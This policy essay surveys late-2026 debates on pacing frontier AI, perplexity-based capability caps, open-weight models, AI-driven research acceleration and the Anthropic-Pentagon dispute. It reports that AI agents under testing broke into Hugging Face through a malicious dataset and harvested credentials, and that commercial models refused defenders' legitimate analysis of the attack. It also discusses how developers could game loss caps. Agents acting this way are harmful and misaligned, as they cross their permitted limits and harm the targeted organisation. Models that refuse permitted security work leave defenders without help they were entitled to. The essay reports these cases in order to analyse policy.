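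Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial pressure can make AI more dangerous but does not want the companies to regulate themselves. Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks listen to their supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator without such backing could report that a company had broken a promise but could not punish the company.

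Other critics think the second step gives too much authority to rich democracies. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes that a body with wider legitimacy certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary, with the United Nations involved. The countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks would have a central role in setting the tests. This would be fairer to people who bear the risks without owning any of the companies, but it would probably take longer to negotiate.

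On 29 September the White House arranged a more modest agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies accepted voluntary internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the audits are both internal and external, and that the White House was considering making the terms binding. Until it does, the companies make the decisions and auditors check them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms as an invitation for companies to press ahead and police themselves.

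### Turning promises into law

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, partly answers Karpf's objection by proposing legislation. Its five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without human guidance, and pacing. Legislators would set the rules, and auditors and evaluators with legal authority would check compliance. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Amodei warned against trusting large technology companies to regulate themselves. The Democrats who take control of Congress in January 2027 have shown more interest in such a law than the Republicans have.

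Anthropic also adopted a small limit on its own pace of development. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model in research meant to make later models more capable. Four such models a year would mean 56 days of waiting, though researchers could keep working with older models in the meantime. The company describes the waiting period as experimental.

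Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum standard that states can exceed in most areas, and he would not let compliance alone shield companies from liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports both points but doubts the strategy behind them. Anthropic tries to lead the industry so that others will copy its safety practices, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". Amodei concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's precautions badly inadequate, so he thinks the strategy speeds up AI development while spreading an insufficient standard.

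### OpenAI's limits and the argument over perplexity

OpenAI's proposals focus on capability itself. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Pachocki argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. As the model reads a text, it gives a probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word). Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities, so lower is better. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it 50% has a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called loss.

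Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Each developer would therefore decide when it had met that condition. Outsiders could verify this only with access to the raw model and a shared set of test text, which would have to stay secret so that nobody could train on it.

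On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, put the idea more broadly in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, as a starting point for shared safety standards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would agree on the limits and have to show adequate safeguards before each increase in capability. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They also credited competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power, so they were asking several developers to accept common limits, not to merge.

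OpenAI published its own loss figures going back to GPT-3.5, and Pachocki acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's progress. In the racing model, where teams cannot make agreements, such openness usually makes the race more dangerous. Real developers might agree to limits, but they would be unlikely to do so without a way to check whether their rivals were complying.

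Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit: loss leaves out much of what makes models capable, developers can easily game it, and a cap would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is the second stage of training, in which a model learns from rewards to do things such as write code and solve science problems, and loss measures only the raw model from the first stage.

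If the limit were a perplexity of 3, a developer whose raw model had reached 3 would not be allowed to improve its predictions further, but could still spend another year teaching the model to carry out cyberattacks or AI research. The developer might also make the raw model predict some unimportant kind of text badly, which would raise the measured perplexity and leave the useful abilities intact.

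Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap. It compares open-weight models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same is true of the leading closed models, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it is, especially under a cap. Developers with no other way to improve their models would put more money and effort into the later stages of training, so the slowdown could be smaller.

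Halving the speed would still help people who want more time for safety research considerably. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a METR employee doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure but considers it much better than computing power alone, because developers keep finding ways to train stronger models with the same amount of computing. Mowshowitz calls perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures. A perplexity limit would be harder to evade if it were combined with direct tests of what finished models can do.

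### Britain's proposed compact

Britain wants governments to set common standards for AI. On the same day as the proposals from Amodei and OpenAI, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

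Governments would make the decisions, and independent checkers would verify compliance. The G20 includes China, so the compact could reach further than an agreement among democracies. But the G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding, so a country could sign the compact and then ignore an unfavourable inspection. Britain has no dedicated AI law, and Burnham has indicated that agreement on international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter. Britain may therefore ask other countries for commitments that its own companies are not yet legally required to keep.

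## The case for spreading capability widely

Safety standards that restrict who may build or download a powerful model also leave fewer people able to resist those who control one. Some writers therefore think the best protection against concentrated power is for many people, companies and countries to have capable AI of their own. A would-be ruler would then face opponents with similar tools, and nobody would have to trust a few developers to behave well.

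### How restricting access could backfire

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest case for spreading AI capability widely in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did, with people still in charge of it. They think the main dangers come from people and organisations using AI for their own ends, and that concentrating control makes those dangers worse.

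"AI as Normal Technology" opposes nonproliferation policies, which limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Examples include export controls, licences to build models and bans on open-weight models. Because the necessary knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, governments would need increasingly harsh measures to enforce these limits. With fewer models available, more of the economy would also depend on each one. In the 2000s, computer worms spread quickly because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows, and a flaw in a model behind thousands of applications could do similar damage.

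Restrictions could also leave a society unprepared if they failed. A government that relied on keeping a model secret might neglect the other defences it would need if a thief published the model's parameters. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing to limit harm wherever it comes from. Early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers would help however AI turns out. Narayanan and Kapoor would also promote competition, open-weight releases and a variety of regulators, and would usually leave control with the people closest to each use. A hospital, for example, would decide which tasks to give its AI system.

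However, open weights do not guarantee variety. If ten thousand companies download the same model, every copy has the same flaws, and the developer cannot fix them remotely.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that open releases could make a superintelligent system harder to contain, so they recommend pursuing such releases cautiously and being ready to change course. They consider catastrophic misalignment very speculative, partly because a system that followed orders too literally would fail early tests before anyone trusted it with important decisions. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face weakens this argument, since OpenAI was still testing the agents that carried it out.

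In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear controls were at least partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no equivalent bottleneck in AI, and because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, they expect restrictions to provide only a few months' delay.

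Advocates of spreading AI capability widely understate the importance of chips. Only a few companies supply them, which gives governments a way to keep newcomers from training frontier models. But chip controls cannot recall model parameters that people have already downloaded.

Kapoor and Narayanan also worry that a government that blocked dangerous releases by American companies might next have to ban open-weight models, and then control who could use closed ones. They recall that US officials once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. This precedent gives only limited support for openness, because encryption mainly protects its users, while a capable AI model can also carry out attacks.

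### The campaign for open weights

Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told Time in 2023 that the biggest risk was for a few people to control both power and understanding. According to Turing Post, he now expects the number of AI builders, meaning people who train, adapt and run models themselves, to grow from a few million to tens of millions, perhaps 100 million. In August 2026 he complained that American laboratories were "building in silos" while Chinese developers collaborated openly, Quartz (2026) reported.

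Hugging Face was also among the first signatories of Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026). The signatories argue that open-weight models let universities and small companies build on advanced AI without paying to train it, and let customers keep control of their data and avoid being locked into one supplier. They warn that without such models, critical technology would be left "in the hands of a few providers".

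Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that 235 companies had signed by 2 August. Google and OpenAI joined even though they offer mostly closed models, while Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

Many signatories would profit from what they recommend. Artzi points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that Nvidia benefits if many organisations train models and none is large enough to design its own chips. Hugging Face, which Nvidia plans to buy, makes its money from people sharing models and data. Anthropic's caution about open weights also suits its business, since it sells access to closed models.

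These motives affect how reliable open weights are as a remedy, though they don't make anyone's argument wrong. No developer is obliged to publish its next model, and one that publishes its best model could lose most of its sales, while signing a letter risks almost nothing. Wheatley (2026) notes in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* that OpenAI released two open-weight models in 2025 but still keeps its most powerful ones closed.

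### What a download transfers

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can study it, modify it and run it without sending data to the developer. But the download doesn't usually include the training data, and it doesn't give the user access to the developer's staff or chips.

A trained model still needs chips to run. A model with 1 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes at least 13 of them. A university can afford that many, but most households can't.

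Chips also determine how much work a model can do. Suppose a developer publishes the weights of its best model, and it can run 1 million copies while a city government can run 100. Open weights would end the developer's exclusive access to the model, but with 10,000 times as many AI workers, the developer would still have far more power than the city.

A downloaded model also goes out of date. The city could adapt its copy to local planning rules but would still need someone else to train its successor. Distillation, training one model on another's outputs, can transfer some ability even from closed models, but someone must build the stronger model first. The open letter defends distillation as a widely used technique but distinguishes it from unlawful extraction. Anthropic wants to stop industrial-scale distillation.

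Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monoliths*, accept that the cost of computing excludes most organisations from the frontier. They propose combining thousands of existing models instead. "Judge" models would rate each model on qualities such as legal reasoning or factual accuracy, and a "router" would send each question to a suitable one. A small company with an excellent model for tax law could then find customers without building a rival to ChatGPT.

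The paper draws on Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows how a group can be more reliable than its members. If three independent judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). The improvement shrinks if the judges make the same mistakes, as models built from the same original model might. A popular router could also become a gatekeeper, because its owner would decide which models got the work. Martian, a company that develops routers, employs several of the people who wrote the paper.

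### Shared access, public computing and data centres

Policies that claim to spread AI capability differ in what they give people and in who can take it back.

| Policy | What people gain | Who can still cut them off |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | A model they can run and change | Whoever owns the computers they run it on |
| Shared access to closed models | Use of a model on the developer's terms | The developer and its government |
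| Public computing | Chips for training or running models | The public body that allocates the chips |
| Data centres in more countries | Local computing and some leverage for the host government | The owner and its government |

Shared access can disappear quickly. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Newsday, Anthropic said this forced it to take both models down for everyone. Fable 5 returned to general use on 30 June. IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026) says the shutdown exposed how vulnerable foreign organisations are when they rely on American software. A Dutch company that ran its customer service on Fable 5 would have lost it overnight, but an American order to Anthropic would not have affected a weaker model running on the company's own computers.

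Public computing helps provide chips, which open weights do not. The open letter asks governments to expand access to computing for start-ups and researchers and to invest in shared datasets and tools. Fortune (2025) reported that an earlier letter, backed by Delangue and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, called for public datasets and smaller open models. These would be useful in fields such as medical research but are not meant to match frontier models.

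A public computing programme has to choose between serving many users and supporting large projects. If it divides 10,000 chips among 1,000 research groups, each gets 10, which is too few to hold a trillion-parameter model. If it gives all 10,000 to one group for a year, that group can attempt a much more ambitious project, but the other 999 get nothing. Whoever makes this choice has power over what researchers can study.

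Building data centres in more countries spreads the hardware but not necessarily control of it. Altman presents OpenAI's push for data centres around the world as part of making AI cheap and widely available. A host government gains some leverage, since it can regulate a data centre on its territory or cut off its electricity. But the June restrictions depended on users' nationality, so running Fable 5 in a European data centre would not have restored Europeans' access. A country that wants protection from such orders needs both a model it can run independently and somewhere to run it.

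### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

Wide access gives capable AI to criminals and terrorists too. A company can withdraw a closed model or suspend a user who appears to be planning an attack. Once people have downloaded the parameters, the company cannot do either, and users can retrain their copies to stop refusing dangerous requests. The open letter's signatories concede that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

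The July attack on Hugging Face is strong evidence of what AI agents can do. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents entered through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and other credentials, and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The company's records of the attack contain more than 17,000 events. The agents accessed some internal datasets, but the company found no sign that they had tampered with the public models it hosts.

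Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack code. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that usually takes days. Supporters of open models were quick to cite this. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a July 2026 letter published by DeepLearning.AI, stresses that closed models failed the defenders after another closed model had attacked them.

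The incident is evidence that defenders need capable models that won't refuse to examine an attack, but not that everyone needs access to them. A developer could provide these models to defenders whose identity it has verified, as Anthropic does in Project Glasswing. Hugging Face says the experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. No open-weight model carried out this attack, but one may soon be able to carry out a similar one if open models stay only months behind closed ones.

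In cybersecurity, history supports the argument that wide access helps defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan note that automated tools have long found software flaws at a scale no person could match. Anyone could download these tools, but they came to be used mainly for defense because software companies could test their own products more thoroughly than outsiders could. The transition to the internet was still painful, and teenagers could bring down major websites. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk this time. Hugging Face had specialists and spare chips, but a village school with the same open model might have no one who knew how to use it.

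Biology is harder for the defenders. In Anthropic's position on open-weight models, Amodei fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker would still need materials, special equipment and practical skill, and that governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous supplies. How well these controls work depends partly on whether Amodei is right about the materials, because screening can't stop someone who doesn't need to order anything suspicious.

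A delay before open release can help if defenders can use it. Suppose the best closed model can find a new kind of software flaw six months before any open-weight model can. If companies need three months to fix those flaws, early access gives them enough time. The same six-month delay would be far too short for developing a vaccine if that takes two years.

None of this shows how much harm open-weight models have caused so far. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that researchers know very little about how attackers use AI, partly because the best-known incident database relies on news reports. The relevant measure is marginal risk, the harm that open models add to what people could already do with closed models and other tools. Anthropic wants safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and does not ask for a ban. Such tests would at least provide better evidence before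 an irreversible release.

### Having access and having control

In an interview with the podcaster David Senra, released on 23 August 2026, Altman described two fears that are slightly in tension, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*. One is that people could lose control of AI, and the other is that one company, model or person could hold too much power. Altman thought fear of losing control could lead people to trade away liberty for safety, and could be used to justify seeking power.

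Altman also mocked an offer that some people in the industry seem to make, in which the public gets cures for disease, cheap goods and entertainment but no say in the future. Such an offer could make everyone better off while leaving all the important decisions to a few people. Altman named nobody, but Wheatley took the remarks as criticism of Amodei.

OpenAI's own plans are open to a similar objection. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) promises everyone on Earth a "personal AGI" and says that many people, companies and countries should be able to build AI and hold power. If the personal AGI runs on OpenAI's computers, people will have access to it but OpenAI will keep control. Altman's April principles have the same gap between access and control. Altman and Pachocki also want an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown, which would give governments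 some say over the developers.

People can control AI individually or collectively. A person who runs an open-weight model controls that copy and can make it do things its developer would dislike, but has no influence over what the developer builds next. Citizens control a developer collectively if their representatives can make it change course, which requires laws and people able to enforce them, perhaps with capable AI of their own. Under collective control, many citizens may have to accept rules they voted against.

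Spreading downloadable copies of a model makes it harder for any government, elected or dictatorial, to control what people do with AI. If a parliament orders a company to stop its hosted model from helping with a new kind of fraud, the company can change the model for every user at once. The parliament can also outlaw the fraud for people running downloaded copies, but it has to catch them one at a time.

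## Whether a lead in AI would widen or close

Downloaded models protect people from a dominant developer only while they stay reasonably close to the best models. In late 2026 they were a few months behind. Those months matter more the faster AI improves. Automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI, could make it improve much faster.

### How AI could speed up its own development

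A better AI system can help its developer build the next one, which can then help even more. Forecasters often study this feedback with a simple model in which the number of chips stays fixed and AI systems do all the research. Progress in this model comes from software efficiency, or how much a developer can get out of a given amount of computing. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

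However, each improvement also tends to be harder to find than the last. The model combines both effects in one number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. The developer then has 2^r times as many AI researchers, but the next doubling of cumulative effort requires twice as much work, so it takes 2/2^r, or 2^(1−r), times as long as the one before.

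If r is 1, every doubling of effort takes the same time. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. If the first doubling takes six months, the tenth would take less than two months with an r of 1.2, but more than three years with an r of 0.7.

Nobody knows whether r is above or below 1. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a median of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They give about a 60% chance that, once AI has fully automated AI research, software advances alone would produce more than three years of progress in less than one year. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimate r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, but their estimates for other kinds of software are very uncertain.

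These estimates compare past growth in research effort with past growth in efficiency. During the same years, researchers also got many more chips for their experiments, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may be due to chips. If so, r would be lower in a world where the number of researchers grew much faster than the number of chips.

The need to run experiments is the main reason to doubt a rapid acceleration. If testing a new design takes a month on all the available chips, ten times as many AI researchers can propose ten times as many designs but can't test them any faster. They might, however, choose their experiments better or learn more from small ones. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from four AI developers to estimate how easily extra researchers can make up for scarce computing. One version of their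 analysis suggested that extra researchers can do so quite easily, but another, which allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, suggested that they hardly can.

Even if r starts above 1, it will probably fall as researchers use up the best ideas. A follower could then catch up with a leader that had run out of improvements, though the leader might have a large advantage until then.

### What a constant lag is worth

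In this model, a developer with the same chips and skill as the leader goes through the same stages a few months later, and feedback doesn't lengthen that lag. But each month of lead becomes more valuable.

If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, a developer that is L years ahead has an efficiency advantage of g^L. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that efficiency was growing about sixfold a year. At that rate, a three-month lead gives an advantage of 6^0.25, or about 1.6 times. If automated research raised the growth to a thousandfold a year, the same lead would give an advantage of 1,000^0.25, or about 5.6 times.

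| Lead | Advantage at sixfold growth a year | Advantage at thousandfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 3 months | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| 6 months | 2.4 | 31.6 |

A follower's disadvantage can grow even if its lag in months stays the same. If efficiency were growing a thousandfold a year, the follower would have to cut its lag from three months to about 24 days to keep its disadvantage at a factor of 1.6.

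Followers can make up for worse software with more chips. Suppose the leader has 10% of the world's AI computing power, which is roughly what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. At the faster growth rate, a three-month lead would let the leader do as much with that 10% as followers could do with 56% of the world's computing power, which is still less than the 90% they have. With a six-month lead, the equivalent figure is 316%, more than the rest of the world combined could match. In practice the rest of the world would be weaker than this, because its computing power belongs to many owners who may not cooperate.

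A milder version of this change has already happened. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem before answering, appeared. Models without this training improved by 6 points a year. A developer four months behind would trail by 2 points at the slower rate and almost 5 at the faster one.

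### How far behind the followers are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high on an index of many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind by this measure. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

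The lag of open-weight models grows by a day every day until a better one comes out. Kimi's was 64 days when Moonshot released the parameters on 4 November. Among earlier models, the lag at release was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. These figures show no obvious trend. Epoch AI, using its own index, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026.

Extrapolating from a single index can be misleading. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) extended the trend in the shrinking gap on a popular index in June and found that the gap would reach zero on 3 December. Raschka later calculated a gap of 93 days for that date. Dborin did not take the forecast seriously, because the average gap across 18 separate tests had stayed at just under five months.

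Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks would take a person. It estimates that open-weight models are about 4.4 months behind closed ones. Closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source software, also estimates that open-weight models' task length doubles every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. But followers can advance quickly by copying what has worked for others, an advantage they lose as they reach the frontier.

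Open-weight models lag further behind the frontier in some abilities. In cybersecurity, the lag was 6 to 7 months in October 2026, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which compared models on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the gap had broadly held by December. Kimi matched Claude Mythos 5, a model from June, on three new simulated computer networks, although neither completed the hardest one. Open-weight models had become considerably better at cyberattacks without getting much closer to the frontier.

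The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open-weight models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so a public test may make a follower look closer than it is.

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Kaplan's December article, which published Anthropic's loss curve, included three unreleased models, dated August, September and November 2026. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. If a leader keeps each model private for three months, a follower that looks three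 months behind is actually six months behind, unless it is also holding back models.

Frontier developers' models are closer to one another in capability than open-weight models are to them. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index in October, and that Google was the closest it had been to the frontier since February. Any feedback from AI research had not, by then, given one company a clear lead in public models.

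### Whether the feedback has begun

The most direct figures on automated AI research come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often the company's agents finish tasks that researchers hand to them. In October the agents completed, unaided, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000.

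Doubling the success rate in seven months is rapid progress, but it doesn't mean research became twice as fast. If AI did 46% of all research work instantly and people did the other 54% at their usual speed, research would be at most 1.85 times as fast (1/0.54). OpenAI's figure also covers only the tasks researchers chose to give agents, which may exclude those that seemed hopeless.

Deciding what to research is still difficult for AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out well-specified experiments, but is much weaker at choosing goals. A developer with such a system might run far more experiments but still depend on a few senior researchers to choose which ones to run.

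Naam (2026), an investor, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that many forecasts are far too optimistic about AI's abilities. He compared the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time with the length implied by popular projections from benchmarks. The projections were 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. This is a strong objection to forecasts that treat benchmark tasks as ordinary work, but a weaker one to the feedback argument, since agents that can reliably do only short tasks can still speed up research if people give them thousands of them.

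Another sign of acceleration is the fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how well its raw models predict text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, finds that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The loss was measured on text from OpenAI's own codebase, so the change might differ for other kinds of writing. The measured capabilities of finished models did not accelerate as much, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*.

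A lab's sudden improvement can have causes other than AI assistance. *gw's Shortform* (2026), on the LessWrong forum, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. That would produce a sudden improvement even if AI had not sped up the research. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when coding agents were still poor, and that Anthropic's sped up similarly in late 2025. Anthropic may have adopted large-scale training for reasoning later than OpenAI. If AI assistance were now driving progress, one might expect OpenAI to have sped up a second time, but nostalgebraist sees no such change in the capability scores.

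The evidence available to outsiders fits either explanation. The case for feedback would be stronger if a developer's progress kept accelerating while its staff and computing power stayed about the same. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI does and how they divide their computing power, which would help outsiders judge between the two explanations.

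### Cheaper training and shared ideas

Kaplan's article also contains evidence that followers could catch up with relatively little computing power. According to Kaplan, better algorithms have contributed more than extra computing to the recent growth in capability. He also reports that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of the computing used had typically been too high.

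If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, then 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million. Many companies and most governments could afford that.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, sees this as bad news for treaties that would control AI by monitoring large computing clusters, because trailing developers might build dangerous models with clusters too small for anyone to monitor. A reply in the same discussion notes that Kaplan's figure covers most of the year's models, so the strongest may have used more.

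A follower also has to know how to train a model that efficiently. Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and finding a good method can take many failed experiments. Epoch AI has estimated that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments and other research, and much less to the final training of the models it released. Algorithmic progress can therefore help the leader stay ahead while its methods are secret, then help everyone else catch up once those methods spread.

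New AI methods spread fastest through published research. OpenAI revealed little about how it trained its first reasoning model, released in September 2024. Four months later, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released the parameters of its R1 model and a paper describing how it used reinforcement learning to get similar results. Other developers could then start from DeepSeek's method. Even without a paper, competitors can learn from a successful product that an approach can work, which saves them from spending years on the wrong one.

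Employees also carry ideas between companies when they change jobs. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI before moving to Meta in 2025. California, where many of the leading developers are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that would stop employees from joining a competitor. Automated research would reduce this spread of ideas, because fewer people would know the leader's methods and the AI systems doing the research couldn't resign and join a rival.

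### Distillation and theft

Distillation lets a follower train its own model on a stronger model's answers without knowing how the developer built that model. To use invented figures, 10 million answers of 2,000 tokens each, at $10 per million tokens, would cost $200,000. The follower still has to pre-train its own model or start from an open-weight one, but it can skip some of the expensive work of discovering what good answers look like.

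On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models. Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in July talks, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

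The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation might explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is three months closer to the frontier than Amazon's Ergo, since OpenAI and Anthropic could more easily sue an American company that broke their terms. But the reason may instead be that Moonshot has better researchers or methods, and two models are far too few to settle the matter.

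Distillation requires access to a model's outputs, which its developer can restrict. The developer can close accounts that send suspicious numbers of questions, or hide the model's reasoning and show only the final answers. If it stops offering its best model to outsiders altogether, they cannot distil it. A leader that had automated its research might accept the lost revenue, because rivals could then neither train on the model's outputs nor use it in their own research.

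Thieves can steal models that are not for sale, as well as the knowledge needed to build them. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres. Someone who stole a model's parameters would gain its abilities at once, but the model would go out of date, as a downloaded one does.

If efficiency were growing a thousandfold a year, the leader's newest model would be 5.6 times as efficient as a model stolen three months earlier. To keep up, the thief would have to improve the stolen model very quickly or keep stealing new ones. Better security would make repeated theft harder, which would help keep dangerous models from criminals but also help the leader stay ahead.

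## Whether laws, institutions and technical limits can check those in control

A developer with a long lead would still have to obey court orders and answer to its board, and a government that used the developer's models would still face judges and elections. People who see AI as a familiar problem of corporate power generally expect such checks to hold. Several cases from 2025 and 2026 have tested these checks, the most important being a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

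### What Anthropic and the Pentagon demanded

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, as Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping it.

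In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

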